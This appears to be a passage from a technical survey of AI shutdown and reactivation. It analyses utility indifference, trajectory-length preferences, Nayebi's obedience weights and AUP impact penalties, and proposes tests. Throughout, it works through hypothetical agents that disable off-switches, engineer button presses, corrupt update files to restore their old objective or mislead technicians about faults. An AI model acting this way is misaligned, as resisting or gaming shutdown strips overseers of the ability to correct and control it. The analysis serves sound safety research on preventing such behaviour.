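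Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question whether the missing probability should count as death, since it can also represent ignorance about what comes next. The two readings can lead to different choices. An agent might respond to its ignorance by assuming the worst possible future. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that future is worth 0, the same as death. If they lie between −1 and 0, and γ is 0.9, it is worth −10 while death is still worth 0, so the agent no longer favours actions with missing probability. Reading the missing probability as ignorance also leaves open the possibility that the agent will be restarted, which death rules out.

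### Compensating the agent for shutdown

Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong proposed, adds a compensating reward that makes the agent neutral about the button. Soares and colleagues apply it to their two-step button case. If a₁ is the agent's first action, U_N the normal goal and U_S the shutdown goal, the agent's utility is

U_N if nobody presses the button

U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

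where f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

Suppose the agent expects a utility of 100 from normal operation and 1 from shutting down. The compensation f is then 99, so the agent expects 100 in either case. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, and that before then it won't give up any normal utility to make a press more or less likely.

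The same equality also leaves the agent with no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is writing software for a forklift. Adding a stop command would lower normal utility by 0.01, but without it the forklift would keep moving after a press, which would lower U_S by 1,000. If the agent leaves the command out, f rises by 1,000 to compensate, and the agent avoids the 0.01 loss. The agent therefore makes no effort to pass the button on to subagents or to preserve its own shutdown behaviour when it modifies itself.

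Soares and colleagues call the other main failure "managing the news". Suppose a coin is about to land, and the agent receives 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the agent would expect 10 if the button isn't pressed and, because of the compensation, 10 if it is. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that people would press the button for it. If people always switched it back on, it could repeat this every day.

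A simpler version gives the two goals fixed weights, such as 0.75 for the normal goal and 0.25 for shutdown, regardless of how likely the button is to be pressed. In an example from Arbital, such an agent could buy a lottery ticket, commit itself to pressing the button if the ticket lost, and plan as though this gave it a 75 per cent chance of winning. Setting the button's state by assumption, as Wentworth and Lorell do, should stop the agent from linking the button to bad news in this way.

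The right compensation also depends on how long the agent will be off. In the small reactivation model, the compensation should equal g, the reward the robot expects to miss. This is 249 for a permanent shutdown and 9.6 if people restart the robot after ten steps on average. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the technician will scrap the robot and a 90 per cent chance of such a restart, the compensation should be about 33.5.

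If the designer always compensates the robot for permanent shutdown, the robot has an incentive to get people to switch it off. It receives 249 for a ten-step pause that loses it only 9.6, so it gains about 239 from each pause, as long as people keep restarting it. If the designer instead compensates it with 9.6 and the shutdown turns out to be permanent, the robot is left about 239 short, which gives it a reason to resist if it foresees this.

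The required payment depends on the robot's task and the timing of the payment, as well as the length of the pause. The robot with one parcel to load needs about 1 for any pause that makes it miss the truck. If the robot receives the payment only on its return, a 100-step pause requires about 123 instead of 82, because the robot discounts later rewards. Under this arrangement, a robot that never returns would receive nothing.

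Until somebody presses the button, a correctly compensated robot has no reason to influence its own restart. If it set a timer that raised the value of being switched off from 1 to 240, the compensation would fall from 249 to about 10, and the robot would gain nothing. For the same reason, it would neither gain nor lose by damaging its power supply. But it also gains nothing by putting down its crate before a pause, since any benefit would reduce the compensation equally. The compensation is fixed once somebody has pressed the button, so if the robot still has a minute in which to shut down, it can gain by setting the timer.

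An impact penalty could usefully supplement utility indifference. When the expected off spell is short, the scaled AUP penalty for disabling the switch is very small, but an indifferent agent needs only a small reason to leave the switch alone. For a ten-step off spell and a λ of 0.67, the penalty lowers the robot's reward by about 0.027. This deters the robot from disabling the switch when doing so brings no benefit or saves 0.01 of effort, but not when it saves 0.1.

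### Trajectories of different lengths

Compensation has to be exact, because an agent that receives slightly too much or too little is no longer indifferent. Thornley proposes a design that is less sensitive to small changes, in which the agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is a complete course of events that ends with shutdown. The agent prefers sorting 60 parcels in ten steps to sorting 50 in ten steps, but has no preference between sorting 50 in ten steps and sorting 100 in twenty. Adding one parcel to either option doesn't create a preference, whereas an indifferent agent would then prefer the option with the extra parcel.

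The agent also needs a rule for actions with uncertain results. Under Thornley's rule, it rejects an action if some alternative is at least as good for every possible shutdown time and better for at least one. Suppose the robot would handle one fewer parcel if it disabled the switch, however long it then ran. Leaving the switch alone is better for every shutdown time, so the robot does that, however many extra steps disabling it would add. The rule gives less protection if the action also helps with the task. Pushing the cabinet in front of the switch improved the robot's score for as long as the robot stayed on, so pushing it could be the better action for every shutdown time.

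All this assumes that shutdown happens once. Suppose the robot works for 8 steps, is off for 14, works for 8 more, and is then scrapped. The length of this trajectory could be 8 (the time until the first shutdown), 16 (the total time the robot is on), or 30 (the time until the final shutdown). Each choice gives the robot different preferences.

| Measure of length | A trajectory of the same length | What the robot has reason to do |
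|---|---|---|
| Time to first shutdown (8) | 8 steps on, then off for good | Secure a restart and resist later shutdowns |
| Total time on (16) | 16 steps on without a pause | Avoid a pause that only postpones its work |
| Time to final shutdown (30) | 30 steps on without a pause | Avoid every pause |
| Whole pattern of on and off | Only trajectories with the same pauses | Neither avoid nor seek pauses |

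Measuring trajectory length to the first shutdown is the riskiest choice. After the robot has been off once, nothing it does can change that length, so it can prefer longer running times to shorter ones like any other agent. Measuring to the final shutdown keeps the robot neutral about when it is scrapped but gives it a reason to resist pausing for maintenance, since it can sort more parcels in 30 steps without a pause than with one.

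Using total running time as the measure works well if the robot has a fixed retirement date, because a pause then shortens its running time and the robot has no preference between the shorter and longer times. But if people extend its service to make up for the pause, its running time stays the same. The robot can then prefer not to be paused, for example because it would catch the evening truck without the pause.

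Comparing only trajectories with the same pattern of on and off avoids these problems. It also gives the robot a reason to prepare for a pause it knows is coming. Among trajectories with a pause at step nine, those in which it has already put down the crate are better. If the pause is uncertain, putting down the crate may delay the robot slightly when no pause comes and prevent damage when one does. Neither putting it down nor holding it is then better for every pattern, so the rule doesn't settle which to choose. The number of patterns also doubles with every step, so the robot can compare few trajectories and its trainers have many cases to cover.

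### Obedience ahead of low impact

Nayebi rewards the assistant for deferring to people instead of relying on low impact to produce deference. With weights α₁ to α₅, the assistant's utility in each round is

α₁ · deference + α₂ · switch access + α₃ · truth + α₄ · low impact + α₅ · task

Deference is +1 if the assistant waits for a human decision, and −1 if it acts without approval or turns itself off. Truth is +1 or −1. The switch and impact terms are penalties between −1 and 0, and the task term is between −B and B. The weights are finite, so the priority comes from making the gaps between them large enough, not from the form of the sum.

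At worst, waiting scores α₁ − α₃ − α₄ − Bα₅. At best, acting or turning off scores −α₁ + α₃ + Bα₅. Waiting is therefore always better if

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅

With B at 1 and weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, waiting scores at least −1 and the alternatives score at most −2. In this comparison, the impact penalty can only lower the score for waiting. If the designers removed it, waiting would score at least 2 and its advantage would grow. The next step of the proof is that waiting never disables the switch, so the one-round result doesn't depend on the switch term either.

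This is why the ordering makes the impact penalty unnecessary for securing shutdown. The penalty only has to make the assistant choose the truthful message with the least impact. For that, α₄ must exceed 2Bα₅ divided by the size of the smallest penalty that can occur. If the smallest penalty is 0.001 and B is 1, low impact must have more than 2,000 times the weight of the task, and the weights ranked above low impact must grow too. In a version published in February 2026, Nayebi suggests rounding penalties up to multiples of a fixed amount, so that very small ones can't occur. That version also changes the baseline from the present state to the stepwise inaction baseline.

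Nayebi also allows for errors in learning and planning. In a single round, the chance that the assistant acts without approval, turns itself off, lies or has avoidable impact is at most a constant times the total error. For the weights above, with a smallest penalty of 1, the constant is about 2.3, so with a total error of 0.01 the chance of failure in a round is at most about 2.3 per cent.

The guarantee for several rounds is much weaker, because it requires the advantage of each correct choice to exceed the most the assistant could gain over all later rounds. With the same weights and γ at 0.9, the smallest advantage is 1, but the bound on later gains is 360. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist only if γ is below one third at most. In fact γ must be below one ninth, because the first three weights are all larger than α₄ and all count towards the later gains, and an assistant with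 so low a γ hardly plans ahead.

For more patient assistants, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards, or limiting their size. But if the same limit applies in every round, it also shrinks the advantage of waiting, and the condition still fails once γ reaches one half. Even when the condition holds, the bound weakens quickly. With γ at 0.1, ten rounds multiply the effect of any error by about 1.1 billion. A separate guarantee that the assistant benefits people over several rounds requires every round to be worth the maximum B and allows no error.

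An assistant that fails this sufficient condition won't necessarily disobey, but a patient one has an incentive to, because shutdown ends its rewards for deference. Suppose the assistant earns nothing for deference while it is off, people are about to shut it down permanently, and it could disable the switch for good in a single act. Leaving truth and the task aside, that act would change its deference reward from +7 to −7 and incur penalties of up to 5 and 3, for a total loss of up to 22. But the assistant could then wait for approval in every later round and earn 7 each time, which is worth 63 when γ is 0.9.

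Neither version includes a restart, although in the later one the world continues to change while the assistant is off. Adding a restart to the example would make the assistant more willing to comply. If people restarted it after ten rounds on average, shutting down would lose it about 33 in future deference rewards. Disabling the switch would lose it only 22, so it would still resist. If they restarted it after two rounds on average, shutting down would lose it only about 11, so it would accept the shutdown. The scaled AUP penalty has the opposite weakness, since it almost disappears when the shutdown is short. In Nayebi's design, the loss from disobeying is the same for a ten-minute pause as for scrapping the assistant.

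Guarantees are harder to give when the robot restarts with altered software. The results for several rounds assume that any subagent inherits the five terms unchanged, and Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever violate the corrigibility conditions. It is feasible to check a limited number of steps, so a technician who inspected the robot overnight could at best certify it for a fixed period after the restart.

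The direct approach also requires designers to specify more than Turner's penalty does, because they have to define which actions count as waiting and whose reply counts as an instruction. But unlike Turner's penalty, the deference term can treat a supervisor's decision differently from a flood that threatens the batteries.

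## What a formal treatment must specify

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) study a single shutdown instruction. They argue that a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it is off, and that a longer interaction amounts to a series of single-step problems. Both arguments weaken if people restart the system. The restarted system can resist the next correction, and what it does before one shutdown can affect the restart and every later shutdown. A formal treatment of reactivation must specify eight things, most of which a model of permanent shutdown can omit.

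### Eight requirements

A formal treatment must specify an on/off variable that can change in both directions, because even a tiny chance of leaving the off-state can change an agent's behaviour completely. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* considers a decision process in which every policy that scores within ε of the best shuts down in fewer than N steps on average. In any sufficiently similar process, policies within ε/2 of the best shut down in fewer than N + 1 steps, provided they don't "play dead" by entering a state that resembles shutdown but has an exit. The result can fail without that condition, however small the difference between the processes. A temporary shutdown also resembles permanent shutdown but has an exit, so a safety result for permanent shutdown may not apply to a robot that people might restart.

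A formal treatment must specify who controls each transition between on and off, and how the agent predicts it. Carey and Everitt separate the person's request, the agent's decision to obey and the shutdown itself, so their model covers both an agent that tries to obey but has built helpers that keep running, and a technician who pulls the plug. A restart needs similar distinctions, although an agent that is off can influence it only through what it arranged beforehand. If the model gives the restart a fixed probability, it can't represent a robot that hides a fault to get back to work sooner. If the probability depends on what the technician knows, the penalty depends on how well the robot predicts her.

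The model needs to track both world time and the robot's running time, and to specify which one each goal uses, because a mismatch can let the robot avoid a pause without penalty.

A formal treatment must specify what reward, if any, the agent receives while it is off. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) suggests rewarding every state in which the task is complete, so that an agent that has saved a vase has no reason to put it back in danger. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent would then have a reason to prevent shutdown, because it continues to collect reward after finishing. The objection holds if the reward stops at shutdown, but if the reward continues for as long as the vase is intact, the agent loses nothing by being shut down.

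A formal treatment must specify **whether the baseline includes reactivation**. If it does, designers must also decide how to handle chance. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who has a 10 per cent chance of walking in and knocking over a vase. The agent should neither stop the person in those cases nor break the vase in the others, so they want to compare each case with what would have happened in that same case, not with an average. The same applies to a robot that a technician inspects overnight and restarts only if she finds no fault, which has a 50 per cent chance. If the robot scrambles its fault log so that her decision is random, with even odds, its average chance of a restart is unchanged, but in half the cases the outcome differs from what it would have been. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to make such comparisons outside a simulation.

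**What survives a shutdown.** The model must specify whether the robot keeps its memory, its accumulated penalties and its objective after being switched off and on again. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* treats memory as part of the state, so a fixed policy can describe an agent that learns. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) discusses work by Orseau and Ring on agents whose memories the environment can modify, as when a technician wipes a robot's memory. If the model omits this possibility, the robot may wrongly expect to remember a half-finished job and leave it in a condition that only it would understand.

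A formal treatment must specify whether the robot's subagents and copies count as the robot. If a copy running on another machine counts, switching off the original changes little, so the penalty for preventing the shutdown nearly vanishes. Otherwise, the original can accept shutdown while its copy keeps running.

**Consistency across shutdown and restart.** In the 2018 version of AUP, a plan's expected score stays the same as the agent carries it out, as long as the impact unit stays constant. A restart that clears the accumulated penalties breaks this consistency. An agent that foresees the change has a reason to exploit it or to guard against what it will do after the restart.

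### An extended decision process

The following sketch, which is not a published proposal, combines these choices in one decision process. The state is

x = (w, z, m, c, g)

Here w is the world, including the time, any subagents and copies, and what the technician knows; z is on or off; m is the robot's memory; c is its accumulated penalties; and g is its installed objective.

While the robot is on, it chooses an action a, and people switch it off with probability s(x, a). While it is off, it cannot choose an action, and people restart it with probability ρ(x). When they restart it, they install objective g′, which may be the same as g, with probability κ(g′ | x). Two further rules determine what happens to m and c.

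At each step the robot's score is

R_g(x, a) − Ability(x, a) − μ · Schedule(x, a)

R_g is the reward under the installed objective. As in the 2018 version, c also counts against any plan except doing nothing. The two penalties are

Ability(x, a) = Σ w(u) · Σ (1 − γ)γᵏ · | Aᵤ(k steps after ∅) − Aᵤ(k steps after a) |

Schedule(x, a) = ½ · Σ | P(y | a) − P(y | ∅) |

The first is AUP's penalty averaged over an inaction rollout. The sums run over the auxiliary goals u, with weights w(u), and over the steps k. Aᵤ is the expected attainable utility of goal u, which counts as 0 while the robot is off. In the second, y is a complete pattern of on and off periods, together with the objective installed at each restart. Schedule is 0 if the action doesn't change the probability of any pattern, and 1 if one pattern was certain and the action makes a different one certain.

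The schedule penalty is needed because the ability penalty is small for a short pause. Let B be the largest difference the schedule can make to the task score. An action whose only benefit comes from changing the schedule can raise the expected score by at most B · Schedule, so setting μ above B deters it. This holds whether the action makes a pause more or less likely, and however long the pause would last.

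### A robot paused halfway through a job

At 3 p.m., a warehouse robot considers moving 40 crates from bay A to bay B, at ten crates an hour. A technician will pause it at 5 p.m. and restart it at 7 a.m. the next day. Finishing the job is worth 0.48, and each hour of moving crates incurs a penalty of 0.1.

If the robot's model includes the restart, it expects to finish at nine the next morning and score 0.48 − 0.4 = 0.08, so it starts. If its model treats every shutdown as permanent, it expects to incur a penalty of 0.2 without finishing, so it does nothing.

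The robot has no reason to avoid the pause if the job is worth as much in the morning. But suppose the crates have to leave on a truck at eight in the evening. With γ at 0.996 per hour, staying on for the 14 hours of the pause adds only about 0.05 to the ability penalty, so disabling the switch and finishing the job would still score about 0.03. With μ at 0.5, the schedule penalty lowers that score to about −0.47, because the pause was certain and the robot would prevent it.

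Neither penalty accounts for everything that happens overnight. If the half-moved crates block a fire door, people are in danger for 14 hours, but the robot may be able to do just as much at seven as it could have if the door had been clear. To account for this danger, a goal would have to score the state of the warehouse while the robot is off.

Suppose there is no truck, but a late delivery arrives overnight and adds an hour to the remaining work. The robot's behaviour at seven depends on whether the restart has cleared its accumulated penalty of 0.2. The table also shows what happens if the technician realises that the crates should have stayed in bay A and gives the robot a new job, worth 0.35, to return the 20 crates it has moved.

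| Job at seven | Penalties kept | Penalties cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the move (3 hours) | 0.48 − 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.02, so it does nothing | 0.48 − 0.3 = 0.18, so it finishes |
| Return the crates (2 hours) | 0.35 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.05, so it does nothing | 0.35 − 0.2 = 0.15, so it returns them |

Keeping the penalties enforces the limit on total impact, but it leaves the crates split between two bays and stops the robot from undoing its own mistake. Clearing the penalties lets the robot complete either job, but it can then finish the original move at a total penalty of 0.5, which is more than the job is worth.

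### Restarting with a changed objective

People often switch an agent off to correct it, and before the shutdown the agent judges the correction by its current objective. The penalty in attainable utility preservation (AUP) doesn't reflect the correction, because attainable utility is what the best plan for each auxiliary goal would achieve, whatever objective the agent actually has.

In the small reactivation model, suppose the robot earns a reward of 0.002 per step from its task and people restart it after 100 steps on average. With λ at 0.67, AUP subtracts about 0.27 for disabling the switch. The robot's gain from disabling it depends on how much pursuing the new objective would advance the old task.

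| Old task's reward after the restart | Gain from disabling the switch | AUP penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.14 | 0.27 | Accepts the pause |
| Half as much | 0.32 | 0.27 | Disables the switch |
| None | 0.50 | 0.27 | Disables the switch |
| Equal and opposite | 0.85 | 0.27 | Disables the switch |

In every row, a schedule penalty with μ = 1 would deter the robot from disabling the switch. The schedule must include the installed objective as well as the times, because otherwise the robot could accept the pause and corrupt the update file so that its old objective loads again.

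Designers could let the robot clean up after a correction by resetting its penalties only when people change its objective. If the new objective is unrelated to the old one, the freedom to have more impact won't help the robot achieve the old one, so it has no reason to seek the reset. But if the two objectives are nearly the same, the robot again has a reason to seek it.

Correction is supposed to change how the robot evaluates its options, which also limits how much consistency designers can require. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between an agent building a successor that shares its goals and keeping its own goals stable. A robot that insists on either will resist a new objective. Designers could require consistency only for the penalty, or find a single measure of success that applies before and after the correction.

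### Preserving the ability to do a later task

Krakovna and colleagues argue that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same environment. They therefore give the agent an additional reward for being able to complete an unknown future task:

β · D · Σ F(i) · E[γ^N(i)]

F(i) is the probability of future task i, and N(i) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it from its current state. Each future task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely. D is 1 if the current task has ended; otherwise it is 1 − γ, the chance that the task ends at this step. β is the highest weight that still lets the agent complete its current task.

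By itself, this reward encourages interference, such as taking the sushi from the customer to keep it available for future tasks. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets the reward for a future task only once both agents have completed it. In a deterministic environment, the reward for a task is γ raised to the larger of N and N′, where N′ is the number of steps the reference agent needs.

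In gridworld tests, an exact version of this method caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. A neural-network approximation caused about one side effect per episode in the hardest puzzle, compared with three for an agent without the additional reward.

The method doesn't protect the off-switch. If the reference agent is permanently off, it never completes any task, so the real agent gets no additional reward whether it accepts shutdown or escapes. Its choice then depends on the task reward, which is usually higher if it escapes. If the agent's own behaviour provoked the shutdown, the idle reference agent is still on, so the additional reward is also higher if the real agent resists. Even a temporary pause of 14 steps would reduce the additional reward by 13 per cent when γ is 0.99.

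Nevertheless, the method already has a second task that begins where the first one ended. To represent a period when the agent is off, designers could insert k steps without the agent between the two tasks and calculate N from the resulting state. The robot would then have a reason not to leave crates where they might fall overnight. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) shows the same kind of preparation without an off period. A robot that plans only for its current task puts a white block in the blue region and has to move it again for the next task, while one that considers later tasks puts it straight in the white region.

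The reference agent would need a matching shutdown period and restart. Krakovna and colleagues note that being switched off is hard to represent as a policy in an environment without a no-op, but a model with an on/off variable can represent it directly.

Designers would also have to decide whether a restart begins a new episode. Krakovna and colleagues start the reference agent at the beginning of the episode so that an agent that opens a door has a reason to close it before the wind knocks over a vase. If a restart at seven in the morning begins a new episode, the reference agent starts with the door already open, and the robot no longer has that reason to close it.

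### Learning the true objective later

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model the correction itself. Their agent starts with a probability distribution over possible reward functions. At some random time, a person reveals the true one, and the agent follows it from then on. If the chance of this is p at every step, the agent's best policy until then is to act as though its reward in state s were

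(1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s)

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. R̄(s) is the average reward in s across the possible functions, and V̄(s) is the average of the best values attainable from s. The agent therefore balances its immediate reward against its ability to pursue whatever objective it receives later.

Rewriting this reward as a penalty for lost ability gives the penalty a weight of p/(1 − p). The weight is about 0.01 if the agent expects the correction after 100 steps, and 1 if it expects the correction after two. The agent should therefore protect its options more when people are likely to correct it sooner.

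Turner and colleagues used the model to score AUP in two gridworlds, with the correction at step 10. AUP outscored an ordinary agent on 78 per cent of 1,000 random objectives in a box-pushing environment, but on 49 per cent in an environment with a person walking back and forth. When the true objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, AUP led by 472 points in the first environment and 495 in the second, and when the objective was the exact opposite, it trailed by 2 and 20 points respectively.

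This approach provides the single measure of success that correction seems to require, because the true objective determines the agent's score both before and after the revelation. The agent can therefore value correction as information. Suppose a robot is 50 per cent sure that its current objective is right, and earns 1 per step if it is and nothing otherwise. With γ at 0.996, it expects 125 in total if it is never corrected. If it earns nothing while it is off but 1 per step after the correction, it will accept a pause of up to 172 steps. It will accept at most 26 steps if it is 90 per cent sure, and none if it is certain.

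The published model doesn't include this choice, because the person's actions don't affect the world and the time when the true objective is revealed doesn't depend on what the agent does. If designers gave the formula's reward to a robot with an off-switch, the robot would treat p as fixed, so it would expect to learn the true objective even if it kept the technician away. Staying on would also keep V̄ high. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximises its own abilities may prevent correction or go where people can't easily reach it.

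To represent an off spell of k steps, p would have to depend on the state, and V̄(s) would become

R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵏ⁻¹R̄(sₖ₋₁) + γᵏV̄(sₖ)

where sⱼ is the state after j steps without the agent. The R̄ terms are the value of the time spent off. The model would also have to allow for further corrections. At present the revealed objective is final, so after one correction the robot would be certain of its objective and have no reason to accept another.

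### What embedded agency adds

The extended process assumes that ∅, "off" and "the robot" have clear meanings. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent is part of the world, so what each term refers to is a question about the physical world.

Doing nothing still involves computation, which uses electricity and produces heat. It is also unclear what an agent should infer about an action it knows it won't take. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that chooses between five dollars and ten by searching for proofs about what each choice would give it. The agent can end up proving that taking the ten would give it nothing, so it takes the five. The statement it proved is then true, because anything follows from the false premise that it takes the ten. An impact penalty could fail in a similar way. If a robot could prove that it never idles, it might also prove that idling would leave its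 abilities exactly as its plan does, and the penalty would be zero.

A formal treatment must specify which physical systems have to stop running for an agent to count as off. A robot's motors may have no power while its processor logs faults, or its program may be saved to disk while a backup runs in a data centre. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* lets designers stipulate that an agent counts as shut down only if it has created no remote subagents, but notes that this may be hard to measure.

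It is also unclear what makes the restarted machine the same agent. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the original AIXI assumes nothing in its environment can overwrite its policy. A technician who installs new software does overwrite it. The paper studies a variant that predicts its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict its observations. Such an agent could at least represent that it might behave differently after a restart.

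Copies make identity harder to define. Suppose a technician restores one backup to ten robots. Demski and Garrabrant's question is then whether each robot should choose as though it controlled all ten. Impact penalties raise a practical version of this problem. If the backup had used 0.6 of an impact budget of 1, each copy would have 0.4 left, for a total of 4, unless all ten shared the remaining 0.4. Copies can also make theoretical guarantees inapplicable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that an environment containing another AIXI is outside the class of environments that AIXI considers, so results that assume the true environment is in that class no longer apply.

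### Tests for a proposal

Carey and Everitt define obedience by intervention: the system must shut down whenever an experimenter sets the request to "shut down", even if nobody would otherwise have made the request. A weaker definition considers only requests that people actually make, and an agent can satisfy it by ensuring that nobody ever asks. Tests of reactivation should therefore also set the request directly. They should check at least four things:

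1. **The robot neither seeks nor avoids a press.** Experimenters offer it one action that only makes a pause more likely and another that only makes it less likely. It should take neither, whether the pause is short or permanent, whether or not the robot provoked it, and whether or not its objective will change.
2. **The robot leaves the restart schedule alone.** It has access to a timer that would restart it early, a way to block the restart and a way to mislead the technician about a fault. It should use none of them.
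3. **A restart doesn't clear penalties.** Two identical robots receive the same jobs, and experimenters restart one of them halfway through. Both should accept and refuse the same jobs, and neither should restart itself when it has the option.
4. **A pause is safe at any point.** Experimenters pause the robot at every step of its plan and examine what happens while it is off. This follows from Carey and Everitt's requirement that shutting a system down must do no expected harm, which stops a system from avoiding shutdown by making itself indispensable.

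The sketch could pass the first two tests if μ is large enough, and the third if c persists after the restart. But these conditions conflict with other things people want from the robot.

Leaving the restart schedule alone conflicts with keeping people informed. Carey and Everitt want an agent to ensure that its overseer is vigilant, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever she should expect that letting the agent continue would be worse than shutting it down. To keep her vigilant, a robot may have to report a fault, which may delay its restart. The schedule penalty, like AUP's, applies equally to true and false reports. To exempt true reports, designers would have to define what it means to inform someone properly. Carey and Everitt's own algorithm relies on similarly value-laden concepts, and they say its usefulness depends on whether designers can approximate those concepts.

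Keeping penalties after a restart gets in the way of correcting the robot, as when it refuses to return the crates. Clearing the penalties after a change of objective would fix that, but the robot would then fail the third test whenever the change was too small to matter to the robot.

Protecting the switch also conflicts with ordinary work. To guarantee that the robot won't change the schedule for the sake of any job worth up to 0.48, μ must be above 0.48. But suppose finishing the crates makes the technician 20 percentage points more likely to pause the robot early the next day. The job scores 0.08 before the schedule penalty, so the robot will do it only if μ is below 0.4, and no value of μ meets both conditions.
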